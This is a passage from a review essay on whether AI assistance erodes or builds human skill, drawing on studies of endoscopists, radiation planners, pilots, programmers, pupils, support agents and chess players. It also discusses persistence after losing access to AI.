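| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the only significant change was the rise in the inexperienced doctors' rate while they had the AI. Neither group's rate after losing the AI differed significantly from its rate before getting it. Of the six experienced doctors, three had a lower rate at the end than at the start, and three had a higher one.

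The trial therefore neither supports nor refutes the Polish finding. For experienced doctors, the margin of error still allows a fall of roughly five points. The measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which an inattentive doctor would be most likely to miss. In addition, the experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that they may have been reluctant to use it, and some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. If so, the experienced doctors had little reason to become dependent on the AI.

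Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it entirely by the final phase. Any loss might therefore disappear once people stop using the AI, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of knowledge.

A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Its doctors also switched between working with and without AI, but their detection rate without AI did not decline. There were 53 doctors, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), and in the rooms without AI, those who started with high rates kept improving while those who started with low rates stayed about the same.

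But doctors may improve over three years for many reasons, and the centre had no group that never used AI to compare them with. The patients may also have differed, even though the researchers had matched the two groups. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients in the rooms without AI and 0.7% in the rooms with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group attributes the gap mainly to differences between patients that the matching missed. They add that studies of deskilling in colonoscopy vary too much in period, population and method to allow definite conclusions.

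No study has yet compared experienced endoscopists who use AI with similar doctors working without it over the same months, so nobody has measured the skilling effect in the strict sense. The Polish result is a reason to run such a trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes such findings as a "signal", meaning evidence from a single study or from a design open to confounding. A lasting loss of skill looks less likely than a drop in attention while doctors get used to AI help, but the evidence for either is weak.

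### "Intuition rust" in radiation oncology

Polyp detection is a narrow task that is easy to score. Much expert work is harder to score, so researchers have mostly studied it by watching people and talking to them. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) describes a year-long study of an AI system for planning radiation treatment, which the paper calls RadPlan, at a North American hospital group with five sites. RadPlan proposes how to distribute the dose so that it destroys the tumour and spares healthy organs, and staff review and adjust the plan. Before RadPlan, specialists called dosimetrists worked out several candidate plans by hand.

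The researchers worked with 42 people, including 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists and seven dosimetrists. They held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which staff used RadPlan and described what they were thinking. By the hospital's usual measures, the system was a success, with planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But after a few months, some staff began to say their judgement was getting duller. One senior oncologist said "My intuition is rusting", and explained that he was less often able to sense at once when a complex plan was wrong.

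Some of the researchers' observations support these remarks. A dosimetrist who normally made three or four plans by hand often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's version. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning manually. When the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists in one workshop to make a plan from scratch, it took them longer than it used to. But staff were more careful with complex or rare cases, and a senior oncologist said he ignored the AI's plan when a patient's anatomy was unusual. A few people kept in practice on purpose, including one who made at least one plan a week without RadPlan.

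The observation about the number of plans is stronger evidence than the remarks about intuition, because it concerns what someone did. But it shows a drop in practice, which may or may not have reduced skill. The workshop exercise comes closest to a test, but Ehsan and colleagues describe it as informal and don't report how long the plans took, either that day or before RadPlan arrived. The paper is also careless in places, quoting a thirteenth and a fourteenth physicist although it lists only twelve.

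Interviews cannot show how much skill these people lost. Someone who says their intuition is rusting may have lost much of it or may only have noticed that they use it less, and people may also lose skill without noticing. The workshop accounts were not independent, because participants heard one another's and afterwards described near-misses they had not previously connected with loss of skill. Some participants also had a stake in the conclusion because they wanted evidence that the hospital still needed them, and one team used records of the AI's errors to prevent a cut in staff. The study also does not show what a year of RadPlan alone would have done, because partway through the year the researchers added a feature showing how colleagues had handled similar cases, which several participants said kept their skills sharper.

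The reports could still be true. They describe how a loss of skill might begin, with people exploring fewer alternatives while every official figure improves. Ehsan and colleagues leave it to future research to measure how fast skills decline and how long they take to recover.

### Which skills pilots lost

Aviation has a much longer history of automation, and its effects there depend on the skill. Casner and colleagues found that the pilots they tested had mostly kept their hand-flying skills but lost more of their thinking skills, such as recognising failed instruments. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds that automation made pilots' minds wander more. But Budzyń and colleagues, in their reply to critics, cite a study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy automation weakens manual flying. The two studies may disagree only about how much it weakens, since Casner's pilots were also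 rusty at hand-flying.

For AI decision support, the loss of thinking skills is the more worrying result. An endoscopist still handles the instrument and a dosimetrist can still use the planning software, but the AI takes over part of the noticing and deciding. However, the pilots had flown with a high level of automation for most of their careers, so their results are poor evidence that a few months of AI could have the same effect.

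Accidents are weaker evidence than these tests, although writers on AI often cite them. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* presents the 2009 crash of Air France 447 as a case of degraded skill. The automatic system detected faulty speed readings and handed control back to the crew, and the aircraft stalled over the Atlantic. But the contributing cause that the article quotes from the accident report is that the crew had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, so they had no such skill to lose. *Flight rules for clinical AI* gives the "children of the magenta line" as an example of skill erosion. This was a senior pilot's name for younger colleagues who followed the computer's line on the display and lacked the skill and confidence to fly manually. Some of them may never have had the skill, so they are closer to an example of never-skilling than of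 deskilling.

Aviation authorities still take the risk to experienced pilots seriously. The International Air Transport Association advises pilots to practise manual flying regularly, and according to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, the US Federal Aviation Administration has issued several alerts telling airlines to maintain their pilots' manual skills. Neither has concluded that airlines should give up automation. Macnamara and colleagues note that automation made flying safer, partly because pilots on long flights no longer had to concentrate continuously.

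### Whether earlier technologies made people less skilled

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that people have often been wrong to fear that a new tool would weaken the mind. Plato worried about writing, but few people now think that literacy made humanity less intelligent. Two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that using calculators improved pupils' arithmetic and problem-solving skills. A third, covering 57 studies and more than 400,000 older adults, found that people who used digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment.

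The calculator studies and the research on older adults give good reason to doubt that tools make people less capable in general, but weaker reason to doubt that experienced workers lose particular skills. Neither tested whether people who had been good at a task for years became worse at it after a machine took it over. The calculator studies followed children who were learning mathematics, often with a teacher who could decide when to allow the calculator. The research on older adults measured general cognitive health, and its association with computer use could also arise because people whose minds are already declining stop using computers.

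Studies of particular skills are less reassuring. Habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years, although this too is only an association. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes the closest parallel to AI at work, a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues. A group of accountants had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade, and when their employer removed it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is only one group, but the result is hard to explain as a drop in attention, because the accountants no longer knew what to do.

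The historical record therefore indicates that tools have not made people less capable overall, though people do forget specific things that a tool does for them. Whether generative AI will follow the same pattern is uncertain. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* suggests that it might not, because earlier tools took over storage and calculation, while generative AI can also compose the argument or the plan. The article treats this as a hypothesis with little support so far.

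### Experienced users of language models

Millions of experienced workers now use language models, but there is very little field evidence on whether they lose skill by doing so. Most studies measure what people produce while they have the AI. *Evolving with AI* (2026), for instance, uses logs from developers' programming software and a survey of developers, neither of which measures unaided skill. The number of characters AI users typed rose by an average of 587 a month, compared with 75 for non-users, and 82.3% of the developers surveyed said that AI had made them more productive.

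Interruptions in an AI service can show how people work without it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research on 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub during a period when ChatGPT was unavailable. Experienced developers were about as productive overall as before, though slightly slower on simple tasks such as debugging. Less experienced developers produced more and better work without ChatGPT. The slowdowns may reflect only the loss of a useful tool rather than a loss of skill. The overall result suggests experienced developers did not depend heavily on ChatGPT at that time.

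*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers customer support agents whose AI assistant suggested useful documents during chats. When the assistant was down, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. That counts against a large loss of skill and suggests that some of them had learned from the assistant. But they had also gained experience in the meantime, and speed does not show whether they solved the customer's problem. Most of the assistant's benefit went to novices, so an average across all agents could hide a decline among the best ones.

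Other research measures confidence and treats it as skill. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves as their use of AI grew. For simple problems, the share who felt confident they could check an answer fell from 100% to 86.4%, which the article describes as an erosion of competence. Over the same period, the share who felt confident they could solve such problems on their own rose from 95.2% to 100%. For difficult problems, both kinds of confidence fell. People might lose confidence because they have become less able, or because the AI has shown them mistakes they used to overlook. The survey did not test people without AI, which would be necessary to distinguish between these explanations.

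## Growth: whether people learn while AI helps them

Growth means gains in skill or knowledge that remain when the AI is absent. Working faster with the AI or feeling more confident is poor evidence of growth.

People who practise something new usually improve, with or without AI. If AI users improve less than people who practise without it, they have failed to learn part of the skill, which is a mild form of never-skilling. Most experiments that make this comparison last an hour or two. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale, and some studies suggest that it isn't.

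One explanation for the mixed results is that an AI's answer takes the place of practice, while people can learn from feedback, worked examples and expert solutions. There is good evidence that people learn little from answers they copy, but what makes AI help instructive is less certain.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a Python library that lets a program do several things at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. One task was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. Everyone had instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes. Half also had a GPT-4o chatbot that could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, that covered reading code, finding errors and the ideas behind Trio.

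The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% reduction, but the difference they report, 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, is about 15 percentage points. The gap is large by either figure and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.010). The AI group also finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). The time limit may have hidden some of the time saved, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed it.

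The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had practised this more, as they typically ran into three errors while coding, compared with one in the AI group. More of their errors also came from misunderstanding Trio, and Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors unaided helped them learn the library. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, and more than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years. The AI group also reported learning less, and some of them wrote afterwards that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding.

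From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of the people with AI by how they had used it.

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
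| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people who left the coding or the debugging to the AI averaged about 33%. The 12 who asked for explanations averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI. This fits the idea that copying answers replaces practice, while explanations teach. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked about concepts may already have been more able or more curious. Comparing only the more successful half of AI users with everyone in the other group also biases the comparison in the AI's favor, and the highest score in the table comes from just two people.

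The recordings also showed some people retyping the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it. They took longer but scored about the same as those who pasted, which suggests that the extra effort of retyping didn't help them learn.

Shen and Tamkin gave the quiz right after the tasks, so they could not tell whether the difference would last. Their participants also had less reason to learn Trio than people whose jobs require it. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when using coding agents, which write and test code with little human input, but they did not study any.

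### Copied answers in school mathematics

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a much larger experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without any help. Some classes practised with only their books and notes, some with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and some with an AI tutor. Both the chatbot and the tutor used GPT-4, but the tutor was instructed to give hints and withhold the full solution. Teachers had also given the tutor correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

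In the working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, pupils with only books and notes scored 28% on the practice problems. The chatbot raised this to about 42%, a relative increase of 48%, and the tutor raised it to about 65%, a relative increase of 127%. In the exam, the pupils with books and notes scored 32%. Those who had practised with the chatbot scored about 27%, a relative drop of 17%, while those who had practised with the tutor did about as well as the pupils with books and notes.

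Practice scores made both tools look much better for learning than they were. The tutor more than doubled practice scores, but pupils learned no more from it than from their textbooks, even though they believed it had helped them do significantly better in the exam. It did no measurable harm, and its margin of error, from about 9% worse to 7% better, excludes a loss as large as the chatbot's. Both tools also narrowed the gap between strong and weak pupils during practice, but the gap returned in the exam.

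The chatbot might have harmed learning by teaching pupils its mistakes, or by letting them copy answers without working on the problems. When Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answer to each practice problem, it was right only 51% of the time. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, so if the chatbot's mistakes had misled pupils, they should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the ones it got wrong. They did not, although there was weak evidence of this effect for arithmetic errors.

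Other evidence suggests that pupils were copying. During practice, the chatbot's arithmetic errors lowered pupils' scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although pupils who were following the solution should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. Pupils' most common message was a request for the answer. Practice scores also counted towards final grades, which gave pupils a reason to copy.

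Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but if copying was the problem, a more accurate chatbot would not have solved it, because copying a correct answer gives a pupil no more practice than copying a wrong one.

A complete solution can still teach someone who studies it. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on problems from four areas of mathematics with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Those with ChatGPT's help improved by 17%, compared with under 2% for those with no help. The gains from human-written help were somewhat smaller than those from ChatGPT's, but the difference could be chance. The chatbot in the Turkish experiment lowered learning, probably because most of the pupils wanted the answer and had little interest in the steps that led to it.

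The Turkish exam took place in the same session as the practice and used very similar problems, so Bastani and colleagues cannot say whether the pupils who used the chatbot would have caught up later, or how they would have done on unfamiliar problems.

### Making answers more expensive

If answers replace practice, people should learn more when they lose more points for asking for answers. Wu and colleagues tested this in their logic-puzzle experiment. A solved puzzle was worth one point, and each time people asked the simulated AI for an object's position, one group lost 0.1 of a point and another lost 0.18. The AI was always correct and gave no explanation, so its help was close to a bare answer.

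As expected, people without AI improved most, by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, followed by those with expensive help (1.66) and those with cheap help (1.32). But the evidence is weak. Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one between the no-AI and cheap-help groups nearly one time in ten. That figure comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. With a two-sided test, it would be about one in five.

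The price may not even have had much effect on how often people asked for help. People offered cheap help asked for it 6.7 times on average, and those offered expensive help asked 3.3 times, but this difference, too, was significant only on a lenient one-sided test. Of the 82 people who could ask for help, 33 never did, which would have diluted any effect on learning.

The evidence that people gained more skill if they worked longer before asking for help is somewhat firmer, but the effect is small. In Wu and colleagues' model, one extra minute of independent work, out of 20, goes with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the final phase, and the lower end of the margin of error is barely above zero. People also chose how long to work alone, so those who persisted may have been better learners anyway.

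### Years of practice on Codeforces

An hour of puzzles or coding is a poor model of how people become experts. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Song Yao followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete. Yao had no record of who used AI, so Yao looked for a pattern of practice that AI use might produce. Someone who submits AI-written code should solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem, and make fewer quick corrections after a failure.

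Among most users, those who practised more in this style after ChatGPT's release improved less. A difference of one standard deviation in style went with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or roughly 6% of the average gain. Yao found no significant association among users who had reached the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest or the International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants work in person without AI. Among collegiate finalists who started competing after AI coding tools appeared, those whose practice shifted further towards the AI-like style were on teams that scored higher. This result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055) and is based on only 67 people.

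Yao proposes that some users let AI replace their practice while others use it to practise better, and that mainly the second group gets through the qualifying rounds. This fits the results, but Yao did not observe how people used AI and instead inferred it from how well they did, which is what the proposal is meant to explain.

Yao also says that the results do not show that AI caused the differences. The style of practice did not change abruptly when ChatGPT came out, and established users did not change theirs at all. The difference between newer and older users was largest on fairly hard problems, where AI should have been least helpful. Codeforces does not supervise its contests, so some ratings may reflect AI use during the contest. Finalists were more likely than other users to have stopped practising regularly and so dropped out of the comparison. When Yao included more of them, the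 AI-like style was associated with smaller gains for finalists as well.

The association was close to zero among users who had started competing before 2019 and strongest among those who started after AI coding tools appeared. This pattern favours an effect of AI, because if the style were only a sign of careless practice, it should also have been linked to slower progress among those who started before 2019.

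### Support agents when the assistant fails

The best workplace evidence that people can learn from AI comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), the original research on the customer support agents whose AI assistant suggested replies and useful documents. The assistant sometimes stopped working for a few minutes to a few hours. The researchers compared how long agents' chats lasted during these outages with how long they lasted before the agents had the assistant.

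After one month with the assistant, agents were not much faster during an outage than they had been before getting it, but after three months they handled chats faster even when no suggestions appeared. The assistant's benefit while it was working appeared almost at once and then changed little. The gain during outages looks like learning because it built up over months and remained when the assistant wasn't helping.

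A comparison between agents makes it less likely that experience alone explains the gain. Agents who had followed the most suggestions in their first month were faster during later outages, while those who had mostly ignored the suggestions were no faster, even though they had gained experience too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that agents who tried the suggestions learned what worked by seeing how customers responded. But agents chose whether to follow the suggestions, and those who followed more of them may have been quicker learners anyway.

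The estimates are also rough. During outages, chats appeared to be 15% to 25% shorter than before, compared with only 10% to 15% shorter when the assistant was working. Agents are unlikely to be faster without help than with it, so the chats during outages were probably different, perhaps simpler.

Two other findings are weaker evidence of learning. After two months, new agents who had the assistant from the start were resolving 2.5 issues an hour, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues decline to call this a learning curve because they cannot tell whether the agents were learning or just following recommendations. Less skilled agents also began to write more like the best agents, but the assistant wrote some of what they sent.

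The outage findings don't fit a simple version of the idea that answers replace practice. Pupils in Turkey who mostly asked for answers learned less, but agents in the call centre who accepted more suggestions apparently learned more. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, suggests that the difference depends on what people must do with the advice. An agent who sends a suggested reply sees the customer's reaction and soon has a similar case to handle, while a pupil who copies a solution is finished with the problem. Tsipursky calls this a hypothesis because neither study varied these conditions at random.

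The agents also used their judgement more than the pupils did. They followed only 38% of suggestions on average, so they must usually have decided they had something better to say.

What the AI replaced may matter just as much. Pupils without the chatbot practised on problems that teachers had written to prepare them for the exam. Agents without the assistant got a short weekly coaching session, in which managers often told them to work faster without explaining how. An assistant that makes specific suggestions during a conversation can improve on that coaching without teaching very well.

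The most skilled agents resolved no more issues with the assistant than without it, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had expected little benefit for these agents, because the assistant's suggestions were based on the practices of agents like them. The agents may have accepted adequate suggestions when they could have written better replies. The declines occurred while the agents had the assistant, so they do not show that the agents lost skill.

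### Learning from chess and Go programs

Board games make it easier to separate learning from assistance, because players train with computers and then compete without them. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, studied the spread of chess computers in the 1970s and 1980s, using data on over 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games. Players with access to these computers improved. *When the Scaffold Stays On* puts the gain at roughly 11 rating points a year, mostly among lower-rated players.

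Chess computers of that period gave players an opponent when no human was available, so players could practise more, and they improved as the practice explanation predicts. Gaessler and Piezunka also found that players who trained with the computers did not learn to exploit the kinds of mistakes humans make, because the computers did not make them. A trainee who practised only with AI-simulated customers or patients might have a similar gap in their skills.

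Modern Go programs, by contrast, give players the answer by showing them the best move. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) analysed 749,190 moves by professional players from before and after the public release of a program that had beaten the best of them. After the release, the players' moves improved significantly, especially early in the game, when uncertainty is highest, and they more often chose the moves the program recommended.

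Some of this may be memorisation. Openings recur from game to game, and Choi and colleagues judged moves by comparing them with the program's own solutions, so a player who had memorised its openings would score well without understanding them. This still counts as growth in the sense that players could make the moves at the board without help. The players were also professionals, who had every reason to work out why a move was good, while a pupil trying to finish an exercise may have less reason to do so.

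AI feedback that helps individuals improve can also make a group's methods less varied. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) studies an online chess platform where players can have an AI analyse their games, and finds that the variety of openings across the platform fell as players gained more experience with this analysis. To separate the effect of the feedback from other changes to the website, the researchers compared the variety of openings just before and after updates to the feedback feature, using unrelated updates as a benchmark. The equivalent at work would be a profession whose members all learn the same good method and have fewer alternatives when it fails.

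### Expert suggestions that taught nothing

Seeing a good AI's expert solutions is not enough for people to learn from them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites research in which AI route suggestions made less skilled taxi drivers more productive but not more skilled, and an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool deferred to it and stopped improving. Shen and Tamkin describe a similar study by Wiles and colleagues, in which consultants without technical training could do data science tasks with AI but not after they lost access to it. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton.

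The results for taxi drivers are the hardest to reconcile with the explanation that fits the call centre. Like support agents, drivers receive specific suggestions, act on them, see the result and soon face a similar decision. One possible difference, which neither study tested, is that a driver can follow a route without knowing why it is better, while an agent can read a suggested reply and see what is good about it.

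What people already know may also affect how much they learn. In a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues, also summarised in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, practising patent lawyers wrote better drafts with AI. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average than those who had not, but they were more likely to score either poorly or well. Autor and colleagues take this to mean that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

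The lawyers' results, like those of the Go professionals, suggest that people need some expertise before they can learn from an expert's solution. The chess results suggest the reverse, since weaker players gained most, though they got an opponent rather than a set of solutions. An average can also hide opposite effects within a group, as it did for the junior lawyers. An employer that tested its trainees and found no overall change might conclude that the AI was harmless, even though some had learned faster and others had learned less.

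How people use AI probably explains part of this variation, but most of the evidence comes from people who chose their own way of using it. They include Shen and Tamkin's programmers, the support agents, and the students in Contractor and Reyes' essay experiment, whose gains lasted if they had used AI as a tutor. Bastani and colleagues ran the strongest test because they randomly assigned different kinds of help. But their tutor differed from the chatbot both in withholding answers and in having the correct solutions. Their analysis of the chatbot's errors suggests that withholding answers mattered more. To confirm this, researchers would need to give both tools the same correct solutions and let only one reveal the answer.

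## Initiative and agency: trying unaided and having a real say

How much people learn with AI depends partly on whether they attempt a problem before asking for the answer. This takes initiative, which means starting a task and persisting with it without first getting the answer. Agency is real influence over how one works and what one decides. A trainee who must follow strict rules can show a lot of initiative but have little agency, while a senior doctor who is free to decide everything may have stopped attempting hard cases alone.

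Agency is difficult to observe. It is easier to observe whether workers have formal authority to decide, whether they feel in control, or who is responsible for the result, but these can differ widely. In an invented example, a claims handler has formal authority to overrule the payout that an AI suggests, but the employer requires a written justification each time and blames the handler only when the handler's own figure turns out to be wrong.

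This handler formally has full authority, and may feel in control, especially if they seldom want to disagree with the AI. But they are held responsible only when they overrule it, since a mistake made by following it has no consequences for them. The arrangement also discourages initiative, because looking into a doubtful claim is likely to mean extra writing and a risk of blame.

Simple algebra shows how much influence the handler loses. Suppose a claim has two possible answers, and the handler thinks the AI's answer is wrong with probability p. Let V be how much the handler cares about getting the claim right, c how much they mind writing the justification, and B how much they mind being blamed for overruling a correct answer. Overruling the AI is worthwhile only if V(2p − 1) > c + (1 − p)B. With no paperwork and no blame, the handler should overrule whenever p is above 50%. With V = 1,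 c = 0.1 and B = 2, p has to be above 77.5%, so the handler will accept some suggestions they believe are probably wrong. A handler who cared only about avoiding trouble would accept them all.

### Giving up sooner after AI help

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments on whether people try less hard after using AI. They recruited 1,222 Americans online and analysed the results of 1,058. One group worked on problems with a GPT-5 chatbot, and the other worked without it. In the two experiments on fractions, the chatbot already had the solution to each problem, so people could get it just by typing "answer?". Everyone then worked on three more problems unaided. People could skip any problem by clicking a button.

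| Experiment | People analysed (AI / no AI) | Solved unaided (AI / no AI) | Skipped unaided (AI / no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 185 / 120 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 308 / 277 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 85 / 83 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one in skip rates in the second experiment.

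The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. To remove people who could not do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with AI could pass by copying its answers. The analysis left out only six of the 191 people with AI, compared with 43 of the 163 without it, so the group without AI lost many more of its weakest members.

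In the second experiment, everyone did three easy problems before the chatbot appeared, and Liu and colleagues used those to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the group without AI a panel of worked examples, which disappeared when the chatbot did, so that both groups lost something. Exclusion rates were now similar, at about 12% and 13%. The difference in solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to six, and the difference in skip rates shrank from nine to three, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.239). Among people who had solved all three easy problems, those who had used AI still solved fewer of the final ones (78% against 85%).

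The reading experiment gives clearer evidence that people give up, but it was small. One group skipped about 20 of 255 questions, and the other skipped two or three of 249. Liu and colleagues also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts that fast. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that people perform worse just after losing AI, and weaker evidence that they give up more often.

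Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation that does not depend on ability. This is doubtful, because people are more likely to skip a problem they find hard, and those without AI had just had more practice. One of the three final fraction problems was identical to one everyone had already seen, and people who had worked it out themselves would find it easier than people who had copied the answer.

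Another difficulty is that everyone was paid the same amount whatever they answered, so skipping was the fastest way to earn it. A comment under Glessmer's *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (2026) argues that people in this position had little reason to start thinking hard when the chatbot suddenly disappeared. Flat pay alone cannot explain the difference between the groups, because it applied to both.

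The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and participants faced the unaided problems immediately after losing access to the chatbot. Nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day, or whether it would grow or fade over months of daily use.

### People who asked for answers

At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the chatbot.

| Use of the chatbot | People | Solved unaided | Skipped unaided |
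|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Group without AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

Educational researchers have older names for the first two kinds of use. *An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models* (2026) explains that "instrumental" help-seekers request the minimum they need to continue on their own, while "executive" help-seekers hand over the task. Instrumental help-seeking supports learning, but executive help-seeking can undermine it. The table fits this pattern, as people who asked for hints did about as well as those who had no AI.

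But like Shen and Tamkin's programmers, people chose how to use the chatbot, and the table suggests that different kinds of people made different choices. The 37 who ignored the chatbot solved 12 percentage points more of the problems than the group who never had it, although neither group got help from AI. They were probably better at fractions or more determined. Those who asked for answers may have been worse at fractions or less determined. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) makes a similar point about students learning to write proofs, where heavy use of help may be a sign that a student is struggling rather than the cause. Liu and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups on three easy problems at the start, but such a short test could have missed them. They acknowledge that this comparison does not establish cause.

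### Two explanations for giving up

Liu and colleagues suggest that AI may change how long people expect a task to take. After AI has answered several questions in seconds, a fraction problem that takes two minutes to solve unaided feels slow and tiring, though it is no harder than before. People who feel this way are more likely to ask the AI next time, which makes unaided work feel even slower.

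They also suggest that people discover what they are capable of by struggling with problems alone. Someone who hands over every problem never learns which ones they could have solved, and may give up on one within their reach.

The experiments did not measure how much effort people expected to make or what they believed about their own ability, so both explanations remain untested. Telling people how long the problem normally takes might help if they have come to expect instant answers, while showing them how well they did unaided earlier might help if they underestimate themselves. The idea that people underestimate themselves also seems to conflict with Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, in which access to a chatbot made people more confident. However, those people still had the chatbot when they rated their confidence, and might have felt less confident without it.

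### Chess players who knew the cost

People may also ask for too much help when they know it is bad for them. In *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani report a 12-week experiment with 216 members of chess clubs, all of whom had trained for at least a year. The players practised against a chess program that matched their level. When a position contained an important opportunity, the program alerted them without revealing the move. After they moved, it confirmed that they had found the best move or showed them what they had missed. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group a button that revealed the best move on request. *AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes this button as the only difference between the two versions of the program.

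Poulidis's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, published by INSEAD Knowledge, reports that players without the button improved by 64% and those with it by 30%. Players with the button did better in training games at first, but the others eventually caught up even in those games. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* adds that the difference in unaided play was still there weeks after the training ended. This makes temporary disruption an unlikely explanation. Liu and colleagues could not test this.

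One player told the researchers that "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Yet requests for tips rose from about five a game in the first week to 11 in the last. According to Glessmer's summary of the paper, 40% of the players with the button said they would choose "no tips" for future training, apparently because they would rather not have the option than have to resist it.

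This trial comes close to the comparison that the Turkish school experiment lacked, because both groups had the same program and the same correct solutions. Players without the button also saw the best move, but only after they had tried to find it, so the harm came from being able to see the answer before making an attempt. Revealing the move did the most harm in positions that were difficult for the player but within reach, and made little difference in very easy or very hard ones. This finding is less certain than the main result, because players chose when to press the button.

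The button also reduced initiative in a way that a skip rate cannot measure. Players who had it played 24% fewer training games, so some of the difference in learning may come from playing less, not only from thinking less during each game. Many also said that using the button made success feel less like their own.

More skilled players over-relied on the button as much as beginners did. The button reduced learning less for players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the experiment, but they still learned less than similar players without it. Poulidis and his colleagues interpret those hours as a sign of motivation, but the hours could also reflect better practice habits.

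*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) explains in economic terms how an extra option can do harm. People can normally ignore an option they don't want, but a tempting one that takes effort to resist can leave them worse off even if they never use it. The model is about junior researchers choosing between a quick project and a longer one, and it allows for cases in which AI leads people to learn more. It could explain why the 40% wanted no tips, but it does not show that temptation was the cause.

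*Regulating the AI Tutor* (2026) found that teenage pupils who intended to use an AI tutor to learn often did not use it that way, and seldom checked whether they had understood an answer. People can thus fully control when they get help and still not do what they intended. Control over the software is part of a worker's agency, but it does not guarantee initiative.

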